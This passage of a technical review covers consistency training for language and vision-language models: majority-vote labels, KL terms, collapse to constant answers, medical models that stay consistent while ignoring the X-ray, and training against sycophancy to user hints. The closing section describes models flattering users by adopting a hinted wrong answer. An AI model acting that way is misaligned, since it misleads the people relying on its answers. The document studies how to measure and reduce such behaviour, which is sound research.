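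When the majority answer is wrong, training on it reinforces the error, just as agreement rewards do. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this problem in models that are rewarded for matching the majority of their own sampled answers. The majority is wrong much more often on harder questions, so the method is least reliable on the questions where a model has most to learn.

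Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the error of a majority label into two parts. The first is random error from drawing a finite number of samples, which their method reduces by making smaller updates when the vote is unreliable. The second is a bias in the answer the model would favour even with unlimited samples. They conclude that identifying this bias generally requires outside supervision.

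Hejabi and colleagues use some outside supervision, because they choose the checkpoint with the highest F1 on validation questions with known answers. This limits the damage from a bad consensus. Someone without any correct answers would lack this protection and could not detect a bad consensus from the agreement score, which rose on all three datasets with poor labels.

### Correct labels for questions without names

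Yu's experiment avoids wrong majorities because it trains on correct answers. It uses the placeholder rewording that Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, introduced for questions about cause and effect. In the CLadder question about the husband and the alarm, he sets it with a probability of 77%. The alarm rings 76% of the time if he sets it and 26% of the time if he doesn't. Overall it rings with a probability of

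0.77 × 0.76 + 0.23 × 0.26 = 64.5%

so the answer to "Is ringing alarm less likely than silent alarm overall?" is no. With X2 and X3 in place of the husband and the alarm, the calculation is the same.

Yu measures the gap, which is accuracy on the named versions minus accuracy on the placeholder versions. His full loss combines cross-entropy and symmetric KL in the same way as the one for MedGemma. He trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5-7B on 1,500 CLadder questions, changing one part of the training at a time. The first three columns below cover 200 other CLadder questions, and the last covers 200 what-if questions from CRASS, which Yu did not use in training:

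| Training | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with placeholders | Gap | Gap on CRASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 54.5% | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| Labels, named version only | 85.0% | 75.5% | 9.5 | 28.0 |
| Dropout consistency, named version only | 96.5% | 78.0% | 18.5 | 25.5 |
| Labels, both versions | 88.5% | 87.5% | 1.0 | 27.0 |
| Labels and KL on the answers, both versions | 87.0% | 89.0% | −2.0 | 25.0 |
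| Labels and KL on the full vocabulary, both versions | 93.0% | 92.5% | 0.5 | 21.5 |

Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training. Dropout consistency runs the model twice on the same question with different parts switched off, and penalises any difference between the two answer distributions. Although this loss is also a divergence between answer distributions, it made the accuracy gap between named and placeholder questions much wider. Accuracy rose by 34 points on named questions but by only 23.5 on placeholder questions. A divergence term therefore doesn't make a model robust to a kind of rewording it has never seen in training.

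Training with correct labels on both versions cut the gap to 1.0 point, or two questions out of 200. Training with the KL term gave a gap of −2.0 points (95% confidence interval −6 to +2), so the two results are indistinguishable.

The starting gap of 8 points is uncertain, since it was only about 2 points on 1,000 questions. The gain in accuracy is much larger and clearer, but most of it comes from learning to solve CLadder questions.

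### Results on unfamiliar questions

CRASS has a large gap to begin with, so it is a better test. Yu compared labels alone with the full loss on all 274 of its questions:

| Training | Gap, Qwen2.5-7B | Gap, Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 27.7 |
| Labels, both versions | 18.2 | 17.5 |
| Labels and KL, both versions | 23.4 | 16.4 |

On the smaller model, training on labels alone closed nearly half of the gap, and the KL term seems to have hurt. On the larger model, training with the KL term did better, but by only three questions.

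The apparent harm is doubtful. In Yu's comparison on 200 of the same 274 questions, the smaller model had almost equal gaps: 24.0 points when trained on labels alone and 24.5 with the full loss. The difference must therefore come from the other 74 questions, where the gaps are about 3 and 20 points. The model trained on labels alone would have to answer 65% of the placeholder questions correctly in the group of 200 and 86% in the group of 74. If the 200 were a random sample, this is very unlikely to be chance. The two tests may have used different training runs, especially since Yu's ablation reports 27.0 points for what should be the same test that gave 24.0.

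The evidence better supports the conclusion that the KL term has no clear benefit than the conclusion that it makes transfer worse. Yu repeated the full loss on Qwen2.5-7B with three random seeds, and the CRASS gap was 24.8 points with a standard deviation of only 0.3. The ablation trained on labels alone with only one seed, so we don't know how much that result would vary.

Even the benefit of labelling both versions is less certain on CRASS than on CLadder. In the ablation, training with labels on both versions reduced the CRASS gap by 7 points, compared with 6 for training on named questions alone and 8.5 for dropout consistency. None of these runs gives a good estimate of how much the placeholder versions contributed to transfer.

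Removing names can also remove information that a question needs. Suppose a question asks what would have happened if a glass had landed on a pillow. If placeholders replace "glass" and "pillow", even a perfect reasoner would have to guess. Yu treats the correct answer as unchanged, but part of the CRASS gap may reflect this missing information. Yu and Zhou found an average gap of 29.6 points on CRASS across nine frontier models released between 2024 and 2026. This gap is easier to explain if some questions have become unanswerable.

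Placeholder rewording is much narrower than paraphrase because it doesn't change the grammar or the order of the sentences. The trained models also didn't always handle other placeholders well. When Yu used names such as VAR_A in place of X1, the gap for Qwen2.5-14B rose from 8.5 points before training to 14.5 after.

A model can also get worse while its gap shrinks. With the standard learning rate, Mistral-7B reached at least 98% accuracy on both versions of the CLadder questions, but its accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 52.5% to 16.0%. The same rate made the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3-mini collapse to a constant answer, so including correct labels in the loss doesn't guarantee protection against collapse. At a lower rate, Phi-3-mini's gap closed mainly because its accuracy on named questions fell.

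### What the KL term changed

Yu also estimated answer probabilities at each layer by applying the model's output step to that layer's hidden states, then compared them between the two versions of a question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average difference at the last layer was 0.155 before training, 0.074 after training on labels alone and 0.028 with the KL term. Yu concludes that the KL term brings the intermediate answer probabilities for the two versions closer together but doesn't close the accuracy gap.

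The last layer matters more than this conclusion suggests, because its probabilities are the model's answer distribution. With two possible answers, the difference in these probabilities is the total variation between the distributions. Felicio found that total variation and the flip rate were nearly equal when she compressed language models. If this also held here, about 7% of the answers would flip after training on labels alone, and about 3% with the KL term.

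The accuracy gap could easily fail to show such a difference. If a model scores 88.5% on one version of the questions and 87.5% on the other, the gap is one point, but the flip rate could be anywhere from 1% to 24%, depending on how many of the same questions it gets wrong in both versions. Yu's ablation doesn't report flip rates, so the KL term could still have made individual answers more consistent.

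### Labels also make distributions more alike

Li and colleagues provide a test with real paraphrases. They fine-tuned OpenVLA on demonstrations of the correct actions with reworded instructions, and in some runs added the symmetric KL between the action distributions under the original instruction and a paraphrase. They tested each version on 250 simulated attempts:

| Training | Success with the original instruction | Success with a paraphrase |
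|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% |
| Correct actions, original instructions only | 82.8% | 50.8% |
| Correct actions, half of the instructions reworded | 82.4% | 78.4% |
| Correct actions for both wordings, KL weight 0.1 | 81.2% | 82.4% |
| Correct actions for both wordings, KL weight 1 | 84.4% | 81.6% |
| Correct actions, all instructions reworded | 81.6% | 83.6% |

Training on reworded instructions without a KL term removed the drop in performance caused by paraphrasing, while the same amount of training on the original instructions left most of it. The runs with the KL term did slightly better than the run with half of the instructions reworded, but no better than the run with all of them reworded. The differences between the runs with and without the KL term are too small to interpret, since two runs of the untrained model differed by 2 points.

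The KL term reduced the divergence from an initial 6.62 to 0.06, but this produced no measurable gain in success.

This result makes sense because cross-entropy sets the same target for every wording of a question. Once the model reaches that target under both wordings, the divergence is also zero. A divergence term can make a difference only before the model reaches that target, or on questions and wordings outside the training set.

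*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) measured this effect in the comparison that Sadrieh's thesis also covers. On familiar tasks, training on varied templates with labels alone reduced the Jensen–Shannon divergence between templates two- to fivefold. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell from 0.109 to 0.032, and adding an explicit divergence term (PPCL) lowered it only to 0.024. On new tasks, the same model's divergence was higher after training on varied templates (0.084) than on a single template (0.070), and adding the term raised it to 0.088.

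### When a divergence term may still help

Among these experiments, the strongest evidence for the divergence term comes from Llama-3.1-8B. When Sadrieh and Štefánik had the model choose from a list of possible answers, its average accuracy was 58.7% with PPCL and 56.4% with training on shuffled templates. With the worst template for each task, the figures were 48.7% and 45.6%. On the other three models, PPCL's average accuracy was slightly lower than with shuffled templates. The larger Llama may benefit from a term that the others don't need, but one favourable result in four could also be chance.

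All of these comparisons use models with at most 14 billion parameters, and most use tasks with a short list of allowed answers. Larger models and models that write out their reasoning may respond differently. The experiments also mainly measure accuracy and task success, where labels should do best.

A divergence term is easier to justify when people use the probabilities themselves. In Yu's experiment, training on labels alone left a larger difference between the two versions' probabilities, and the KL term removed more than half of that difference without clearly lowering accuracy on CLadder.

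The term may also be useful when correct answers are scarce and the consensus is poor, as on WiC. Matching distributions does not require the model to adopt the majority answer, and swarm distillation's results on the three difficult datasets suggest that this may help. But matching distributions doesn't identify the right answer either, so even a small set of correctly labelled questions would help detect a wrong consensus before training reinforces it.

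## Models that become consistent by ignoring the question or the image

A model that gives the same answer to every question gets a perfect score under either kind of objective. Suppose it answers yes with probability p whatever the image and the wording. Any two paraphrases then have identical answer distributions, so their symmetric KL, Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation are all zero. If p is close to 1, sampled answers also agree almost always, and a reward for agreement is near its maximum. Neither objective provides a gradient out of this state, so another part of the training has to prevent the model from collapsing into it.

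### How models collapse

Shifting both wordings towards the same answer can lower the divergence without bringing their margins closer together. Adding 5 to both margins of the pleural pair leaves their difference at 9.375, but the symmetric KL falls from 3.05 to 0.06 because both probabilities of yes are now close to 100%. The loss also encourages this shift because it pushes the uncertain answer harder than the confident one. All questions share the adapter's weights, so if the more confident answer in a pair is usually yes, training on many pairs will raise the margin of every question.

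When Sadanandan and Behzadan trained MedGemma-4B on the divergence alone, it collapsed to answering yes within the first pass through the training data, or about 63 updates. If this run used the same settings as the final one, the learning rate had not yet reached its full value, because the warm-up lasted 100 updates. The margins of paired wordings also became nearly equal, so a common shift in the margins can't be the whole explanation.

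Including correct labels in the loss doesn't always prevent collapse. Yu trained Phi-3-mini with both loss terms at a learning rate of 0.0001, and by update 50 the model gave the same answer to every question. The same rate worked for the larger Qwen models and Llama.

The labels may have offered little resistance because Phi-3-mini was close to guessing. It began with 58.5% accuracy on questions with names and 54.0% on those with placeholders. If a yes/no model has accuracy A and is equally confident on every question, with confidence that matches its accuracy, its average cross-entropy is

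H(A) = −A log A − (1 − A) log(1 − A)

At 55% accuracy, the cross-entropy is 0.688. A constant 50/50 answer raises it only to 0.693, so the model can ignore the questions and reduce its divergence to zero with almost no increase in cross-entropy. At MedGemma's 84.2% accuracy, the cross-entropy is 0.436, so a constant answer would raise it much more. Qwen2.5-7B also started at about 55% accuracy but learned the task, so low starting accuracy isn't enough to cause collapse.

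### Four ways to prevent collapse

Correct labels are the most direct protection against a model learning to ignore the question or the image. In the MedGemma experiment, adding them to the loss kept accuracy above 80% throughout training. This protection is weaker when most of the labels are the same. If 81% of the labels are yes, a model that ignores both the question and the image and always gives yes a probability of 81% has a cross-entropy of only 0.49, and its most probable answer is right 81% of the time.

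LLaVA-Rad, a radiology model, comes close to this on Spanish X-rays without any consistency training. On 732 PadChest questions, it was 82.6% accurate and its answers flipped on only 1.5% of them. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan leave out the model's PadChest scores because it is extremely biased towards answering yes.

A penalty for diverging from the original model needs no labels, and it discourages the trained model from always answering yes, because the penalty is large wherever the original model gives a confident no. But it also favours keeping the original model's contradictions, pulling the first wording of the pleural question towards 99.98% yes and the second towards 34.9%. If a strong consistency term forces both wordings to share one distribution, and the penalty is the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one, the probability of yes settles at the average,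 67.4%.

This would stop the answer from flipping between paraphrases without causing a collapse, but the trained model would have the average of the original model's mistakes. The penalty also doesn't help if the original model already says yes to nearly everything. Neither Sadanandan and Behzadan nor Yu used such a penalty.

Early stopping leaves the loss unchanged and only limits how far training goes. Yu cut Phi-3-mini's learning rate to a twentieth and stopped after 70 updates. In a variant of this run, the adapter changed the feed-forward part of each layer instead of the attention part:

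| Updates | Accuracy with names | Accuracy with placeholders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.5% | 54.0% | 4.5 |
| 25 | 58.0% | 54.5% | 3.5 |
| 50 | 57.0% | 53.5% | 3.5 |
| 75 | 51.0% | 49.0% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 0.0 |

The gap closed because the model's performance fell to chance on both versions. Stopping training when the gap was smallest would have produced the worst model in the table.

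The same thing nearly happened with Mistral-7B. Yu used the earliest checkpoint at which accuracy on the two versions differed by no more than one point. This was update 150, when accuracy was about 60% on both. A limit of two points would have selected update 75, when accuracy was 50.0% and 48.5%.

Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, is a better basis for choosing a checkpoint when the questions are unlabelled. After training with the combined loss, MedGemma said yes to 76 of 158 questions and flipped on seven, which gives a kappa of about 0.91. If it had said yes to 150, the same seven flips would give a kappa of about 0.54. Swarm distillation used kappa to decide when to stop training. However, kappa can only be used to choose among the checkpoints that a run produces, so a model that collapses within 63 updates needs frequent checks.

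A model can also have a kappa of 1 without using the image, for example by answering yes to every question about an enlarged heart and no to every question about a pneumothorax. Using correct labels doesn't rule this out if the name of the finding predicts most of them.

### The four-quadrant test

In *Consistent but Dangerous*, from March 2026, Sadanandan and Behzadan look for this failure by asking each question again without the image. They leave out the image tokens completely instead of supplying a blank picture. The test then sorts each question by whether all its wordings get the same answer and whether the answer to the original wording changes without the image:

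| | Answer changes without the image | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to all wordings | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Different answers | Fragile | Worst |

The flip rate doesn't distinguish between the two categories in the first row. A model whose answers are all in the Dangerous category has a flip rate of zero.

Sadanandan and Behzadan tested MedGemma-4B and LLaVA-Rad before and after training them for consistency. On MIMIC-CXR, they used 98 questions for MedGemma and 78 for LLaVA-Rad, about half of them with the answer yes. The last column below adds the Dangerous and Worst categories:

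| Model | Flip rate | Dangerous | All answers unchanged without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.9% | 25.5% | 55.1% |
| with an adapter in layers 15 to 19 | 20.4% | 58.2% | 65.3% |
| with an adapter in all 34 layers | 4.1% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8% | 65.4% | 79.5% |
| with an adapter | 21.8% | 56.4% | 67.9% |

With the full adapter, MedGemma almost stopped changing its answers when questions were paraphrased, but more than three quarters of its answers were now both consistent across paraphrases and the same with or without the image. These "Dangerous" answers tended to be confident, so a clinic that sent only uncertain cases to a radiologist would miss them.

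Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that consistency training encourages shortcuts based on the question's text. They report a correlation of −0.89 between the flip rate and the Dangerous fraction across the ten combinations of model and image collection.

### Correct answers that look text-reliant

The test can put even a perfect model in the Dangerous category. Suppose a model answers every question correctly with the image and always answers yes without it. When the finding is present, the model answers yes both times, so the test counts all of those answers as text-reliant. They make up 50% of the answers on a balanced set and 81% on the PadChest questions. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model with a Dangerous fraction above 50%, which would flag this perfect model on PadChest.

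The paper addresses part of this objection by separating the PadChest results by correct answer. With the full adapter, MedGemma's answers were Dangerous on all the questions whose correct answer was no and 52% of those whose correct answer was yes. A model that always answers yes without an image would show the reverse pattern, so a simple bias toward yes can't explain these results.

But the problem doesn't depend on a bias towards yes. A perfect model matches its text-only answer whenever the text-only answer is correct, so its Dangerous fraction equals its text-only accuracy. The paper's figures are enough to calculate that accuracy for PadChest. When removing the image changes a yes/no answer, exactly one of the two answers is right, and when it doesn't, both are right or both are wrong:

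| Model on PadChest | Accuracy with the image | Accuracy without it | Accuracy of the Ideal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.3% | 98% | 6.2% |
| with an adapter in layers 15 to 19 | 71.7% | 98% | 26.1% |
| with an adapter in all 34 layers | 41.5% | 62% | 1.5% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 82.6% | 82% | (none) |
| with an adapter | 61.7% | 96% | 0.0% |

MedGemma was right more than twice as often without the X-ray as with it. If a perfect model gave the same text-only answers as MedGemma, the test would class 98% of its answers as "Dangerous". Nearly all of MedGemma's answers that the test classed as "Ideal" were wrong.

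Always answering yes would give only 81% accuracy, so most of the remaining answers must be predictable from the questions' text. The set is also a flip bank, and its selection may have favoured questions on which the image misled MedGemma. Whatever the cause, these PadChest results don't reliably show whether a model uses images well.

The text-only test does put a limit on how much the image can help. If removing the image changes a share c of the answers, then

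accuracy with the image ≤ text-only accuracy + c

With the full adapter, c was 19.4% on MIMIC-CXR. Sadanandan and Behzadan report 84.3% accuracy for a full adapter on the larger MIMIC-CXR set in *PSF-Med*. If that accuracy also held on the 98 questions, at least 65% of the text-only answers would have to be correct. This is possible even in a set with equally many yes and no answers, if some findings are usually present and others usually absent.

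### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

The Dangerous fraction can't exceed the share of questions with consistent answers, so the two tend to rise together. If several models all keep 70% of their answers when the image is removed, whether or not those answers flip between wordings, each model's Dangerous fraction is 0.7 × (1 − flip rate). Across these models, the Dangerous fraction has a correlation of −1 with the flip rate, even though they all depend on the image equally.

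For MedGemma on MIMIC-CXR, the Dangerous category grew from 25 to 77 questions with the full adapter, while the total number of answers that stayed the same without the image rose from 54 to 79. Just over half of the Dangerous category's growth, 27 of 52 questions, therefore came from the shrinking Worst category. Those answers already didn't depend on whether the image was present, so becoming consistent did not reduce their reliance on it.

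The share of all unchanged answers is a fairer measure because the flip rate doesn't limit it. Its correlation with the flip rate is still −0.83, but this depends heavily on two PadChest results: MedGemma's 81.7% flip rate on questions collected because they produced flips, and LLaVA-Rad's answering yes almost every time. Without them, the correlation across the other eight results is −0.49, which could easily be chance.

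MedGemma's own change is better evidence. Its share of unchanged answers rose from 55% to 81%, and an increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance with 98 questions.

For LLaVA-Rad, by contrast, training reduced flips on MIMIC-CXR from 24 to 17 and unchanged answers from 62 to 53, out of 78 questions. Both improvements could be due to chance, but they give no sign that consistency requires relying less on the image. On PadChest, training reduced the model's Dangerous fraction from 98.5% to 44.7% but raised its flip rate from 1.5% to 25.4%. The model seems to have partly stopped answering yes to everything, but this was not useful, since all 219 answers in the Ideal category were wrong.

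### Which loss the adapters used

*Consistent but Dangerous* describes the training loss as symmetric KL and doesn't mention correct labels. But the adapters in the four-quadrant test were probably trained with the combined loss, because they had not collapsed, and the same researchers had found that MedGemma collapses when trained with symmetric KL alone.

Other sources support this. The adapter in layers 15 to 19 has the same size and settings as the one from the LoRA experiment. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) write that they reuse that earlier adapter, and their question sets are the same sizes as those in the four-quadrant test (98 from MIMIC-CXR and 861 from PadChest). The lab has also published later versions trained on more data. The model card for one of them, saillab's *MedGemma-4B Targeted LoRA (Layers 15-19)*, gives the loss as cross-entropy plus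 symmetric KL. The card for another, *MedGemma-4B Full LoRA (Layers 0-33)*, describes the all-layer adapter as part of the same LoRA study.

The evidence is indirect, and the descriptions don't match completely. *Attention Without Grounding* lists three of the four attention matrices for the adapter in layers 15 to 19, while the LoRA paper lists all four and the feed-forward part.

If the adapters did use the combined loss, correct labels prevented collapse, but more answers still became independent of the image. The labels may have contributed to this, because cross-entropy rewards a model for learning which findings are usually present. An adapter trained on labels alone would show whether the divergence term contributed, but the four-quadrant test doesn't include one.

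### Blank images and other patients' images

*PSF-Med* replaces the X-ray with a blank picture or with another patient's X-ray. The results for about 2,500 MIMIC-CXR questions about the presence of a finding are:

| Model | Flip rate | Flip rate with a blank image | Same answer with a blank image | Answer changes with another patient's image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 18.2% | 44.3% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
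| MedGemma-27B | 9.4% | 15.2% | 85.0% | 19.6% |
| CheXagent | 28.1% | 29.3% | 71.2% | 26.4% |

Sadanandan and Behzadan emphasise that MedGemma-27B has the fewest flips and is the least affected by changes to the image. CheXagent, a model specialised in chest X-rays, is an exception to this trade-off because it flips more often than MedGemma-4B and depends less on the image.

The flip rates with blank images are evidence against a simple text shortcut. Sadanandan and Behzadan reason that if a model's consistency comes from analysing the image, removing the image should cause more flips. All three models flipped more often without the image, and MedGemma-4B's flip rate more than doubled. Ignoring the image would therefore make MedGemma-4B less consistent, unless training also made its text-only answers stable.

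An intervention can also reduce both flips and reliance on text. Clamping Feature 3818, the feature that changes with a question's wording, cut MedGemma-4B's flips by about a third. It also lowered the share of answers that stayed the same when the image was blank from 66.4% to 63.1%, and raised the share that changed when the X-ray was swapped for another patient's from 30.8% to 32.4%. These last two changes are small, but both are consistent with less reliance on text.

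Removing the image gives the model an unusual input, for which it might have a default answer. Swapping in another patient's X-ray avoids this problem. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan paired each question with X-rays from five other patients. Depending on the model and the image collection, 26% to 77% of the Ideal answers were unaffected by these swaps. Some answers that had seemed to rely on the image therefore depended on having an X-ray, but not on whose it was.

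The swaps also support the paper's main concern, because 78% to 97% of the Dangerous answers stayed the same. If half of the replacement X-rays showed the finding, a perfect model would keep its answer in only about half of the swaps. The Dangerous category therefore seems to contain many answers that don't depend on what the X-ray shows, though the label doesn't show which ones.

Random swaps still need a baseline. If a share π of the X-rays show the finding, two random ones require different answers with probability

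2π(1 − π)

This figure is 50% when half of the X-rays show the finding, 31% when 81% do, and 18% when 10% do. MedGemma-4B's 30.8% could therefore indicate weak image use or be exactly what a perfect model would show, depending on how common the findings are.

Choosing a replacement X-ray whose correct answer differs from the original's solves this problem. The researcher asks the same question about one X-ray with the finding and one without, so a perfect model changes its answer every time. With greedy decoding, a model that ignores the image gives the same answer both times, so exactly one is right in each pair, however well the question's wording predicts the answer.

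### Heatmaps can't settle the question

Developers sometimes present a heatmap of a model's attention as evidence that it used the right part of an image. Attention weights determine how much information each token takes from the others. *PSF-Med* reports that, in 200 PadChest cases, when the answer flipped, attention covered 8.4% of the area a radiologist had marked, compared with 14.2% when it didn't. If attention showed which parts of the image affect the answer, this would suggest that flips occur when the model fails to use the evidence.

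In *Attention Without Grounding* (July 2026), Sadanandan and Behzadan test that assumption by covering one small square of the X-ray at a time and measuring how much the margin changes. For MedGemma-4B, they do this for all 256 squares to map which parts of the image affect the answer, then compare that map with the attention heatmap.

On PadChest, the rank correlation between the two was −0.10 for the ordinary model, −0.05 with the adapter in layers 15 to 19 and −0.17 with the full adapter. On X-rays from Vietnam, it was between 0.05 and 0.06 for all three versions. Attention is therefore a poor indicator of what affects MedGemma's answers, and *PSF-Med*'s comparison of flipped and stable answers is weak evidence about image use.

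The occlusion maps are more informative, and they don't show that consistency training made MedGemma rely on the wrong part of the image. The share of the occlusion effect inside the radiologist's box was 14.8% for the ordinary model, 14.7% with the smaller adapter and 18.0% with the full one. This share could rise even if the image mattered less overall. But the model with the fewest flips was, if anything, slightly more sensitive to the relevant area, relative to the rest of the image.

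A model's attention can agree with an occlusion map even when the image hardly affects its answers, so a heatmap also needs a test of whether the model uses the image. In LLaVA-Rad, attention correlated positively with the occlusion map (0.14), yet 99.1% of answers stayed the same without the image.

How much CheXagent used the image depended on the dataset. On the Vietnamese X-rays, covering the radiologist's box changed its margin by 0.57 more than covering a random area of the same size. On PadChest, the difference was only 0.04 and compatible with zero. A model may therefore pass a test of whether it uses the image at one hospital and fail the same test at another.

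### Images that require a different answer

Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, test general-purpose models on photographs. They note that when there are few possible answers, a model's answer can stay the same by chance after the image is removed. They therefore blur the image in seven steps and count an answer as unchanged only if it stays the same at every step. If a model guessed independently each time on a yes/no question, its answer would stay the same at all seven steps with probability (½)⁷, or 0.8%.

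But a model may give the same answer every time once the image is too blurred to recognize. On RePOPE, a set of yes/no questions about whether an object is in a photograph, about half of the answers stayed the same through every step. Of these, 93.3% were correct, while accuracy on the whole set fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. A model that is accurate on clear images but always answers yes on heavily blurred ones would produce almost the same result if half of the correct answers are yes. Half of its answers would stay the same, about 93% of those would be correct, and overall accuracy would fall to 50%. The test reduces random matches, but when a model has a default answer, it has the same weakness as removing the image.

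The paper's matched pairs avoid this problem. One pair shows an ordinary ostrich and an ostrich edited to have three legs, and the model has to say how many legs the animal has. On 197 such pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got 138 of the ordinary images right but only six of the edited ones. In 131 of those 138 pairs, it gave the same answer for the edited image as for the ordinary one. With the wording "Count the legs of this animal", it did so in 120 of 132. The model is about equally insensitive to the edit under both wordings, which a flip rate measured on these images could not detect.

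Information from the image often reached the language model but did not determine its answer. Zhou and colleagues trained probes to read the count from the hidden states. In about half of the cases where Qwen2.5-VL-3B gave the familiar count, a probe at some middle layer assigned more than 50% probability to the correct count.

Editing an X-ray this convincingly is difficult, so it is easier to choose two real X-rays with opposite correct answers. These also differ in many irrelevant ways, so a changed answer alone doesn't prove that the model used the finding. Getting both answers right across many pairs is much stronger evidence.

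Such pairs can also help in training. Sadanandan and Behzadan propose rewarding consistency only when the answer differs from the text-only answer. This would be harmful whenever the text-only answer is correct. For example, if a model is asked whether an X-ray shows an effusion, says yes without seeing the image, and the X-ray does show one, the model could earn the reward only by answering incorrectly.

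Training on matched pairs with correct labels keeps a model from reaching a low loss by ignoring the image. Suppose every question comes with one X-ray for which the answer is yes and one for which it is no. A model that ignores the image does best by giving each answer a probability of 50%, so its average cross-entropy can't fall below 0.69, however consistent it is across wordings.

Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ordinary and edited images with a reward based mainly on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy on the subset they analysed rose from 11.6% to 65.2%. The training images came from the same collection, with small changes in colour and noise, so part of the gain may be memorisation. No published experiment seems to have combined pairs of ordinary and edited images with a paraphrase objective. Doing so would directly test whether a model can become more consistent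 without relying less on the image.

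## Consistency when the prompt carries a hint or pressure

Language models often change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the user adds a hint such as "I think the answer is B", even though the hint has no bearing on which answer is correct. Researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy. To reduce it, they have adapted consistency training by training the model to answer as it would without the hint.

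The prompt without the hint, called the clean prompt, is a natural reference for the prompt with the hint. A pair of paraphrases has no such reference. Training should change only the answer to the prompt with the hint, so the loss should be one-way.

Hints also differ from paraphrases because they can be evidence about the correct answer. If users who suggest an answer are right 80% of the time, and the model alone is right 60% of the time, the model loses accuracy by ignoring their suggestions. Training a model to ignore hints therefore makes sense only when the hints carry no reliable information about the answer.

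### Matching responses, hidden states or rates

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, match the whole response. In their method, BCT, the original model π₀ first answers the clean prompt. The researchers then add a hint towards a randomly chosen option and fine-tune the model π to give the same response y, including its written reasoning:

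L = −log π(y | prompt with hint), where y is drawn from π₀(· | clean prompt)

This is ordinary cross-entropy with the model's own response as the label. Because Chua and colleagues sample y at temperature 1, the average loss is lowest when the model's responses with the hint have the same distribution as the original model's responses without it. BCT thus matches distributions in one direction, although each training example contains only one response.

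They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such examples and measured how much more often it chose a particular wrong option when a hint pointed to that option. On new tasks, this excess fell from 23% to 3%, compared with 16% after similar training without hints. For eight other kinds of bias, such as a misleading argument in the prompt, the average excess fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% after the training without hints.

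Learning to ignore a user's opinion did not make the model less sensitive to paraphrasing. On 600 questions, each asked in ten wordings, the average entropy of its answers was 1.01 bits before training and 1.10 bits afterwards, the same as without hints.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, match hidden states. They first tried activation patching on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Copying the hidden states from the clean prompt into the run with the hint, at every layer and position, raised the share of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong answer from 49% to 86%. The share could not go much higher, because the model is only 61% accurate without hints and, if its errors are spread evenly over the three wrong options, picks each of them 13% of the time.

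Their method, activation consistency training (ACT), trains the model to produce these hidden states itself:

L = average over layers and tokens of ‖h(prompt with hint) − h₀(clean prompt)‖²

Here h is a hidden state in the model under training and h₀ is the corresponding state in the original model. The average covers only the tokens after the hint, which both prompts share, because training on all positions was unstable. ACT never uses a response, so it does not directly control the final answer.

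Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, match only how often the model does one chosen thing, here picking the option that the hint favours. They sample 128 responses to each version of a question and compute the rates p_hint and p_clean. Each response to the prompt with the hint then earns

r = −(p_hint − p_clean)(T − p_hint)

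where T is 1 if the response picks the hinted option and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the model picks that option 40% of the time with the hint and 5% without it. A response that picks it earns −0.21 and any other response earns 0.14, so the rate falls. Once the two rates are equal, every response earns zero.

Before GRPO standardises these rewards, maximising them is equivalent to minimising ½(p_hint − p_clean)². For a yes/no property, the absolute difference between the rates is the total variation distance, so rate matching is a distribution-level objective that uses rewards for sampled decisions. Unlike a reward for agreement, rate matching doesn't favour certainty. A model that picks an option 30% of the time both with and without the hint already minimises this objective.

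### Sycophancy in Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT with two other methods. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer its response to the clean prompt over its response to the prompt with the hint. The other method fine-tunes on old responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The table shows how often each model avoided the user's wrong answer, followed by its accuracy without hints, both on the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark:

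| Model | No training | Old responses | DPO | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 61.0% | 61.8%, 52.8% | 72.0%, 60.9% | 64.0%, 58.6% | 61.7%, 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 76.9% | 70.3%, 77.3% | 71.9%, 77.2% | 82.4%, 77.7% | 80.0%, 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1%, 65.9% | 64.0%, 65.3% | 66.1%, 65.3% | 73.3%, 66.5% | 74.0%, 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 81.4% | 73.0%, 79.7% | 72.5%, 82.9% | 80.1%, 83.3% | 79.5%, 82.3% |
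| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 90.3% | 81.4%, 66.4% | 73.0%, 89.6% | 86.7%, 87.8% | 89.2%, 89.1% |

ACT and BCT raised the first score by 10 to 15 points on the Gemma models, but a lot of sycophancy remained. Gemma 3 27B could score about 94% if hints had no effect, by the same reasoning as for Gemma 2 2B, so BCT closed less than half of the gap to that score. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, by far the strongest of the five models, BCT raised the score by only three points and ACT's gain was within the margin of error.

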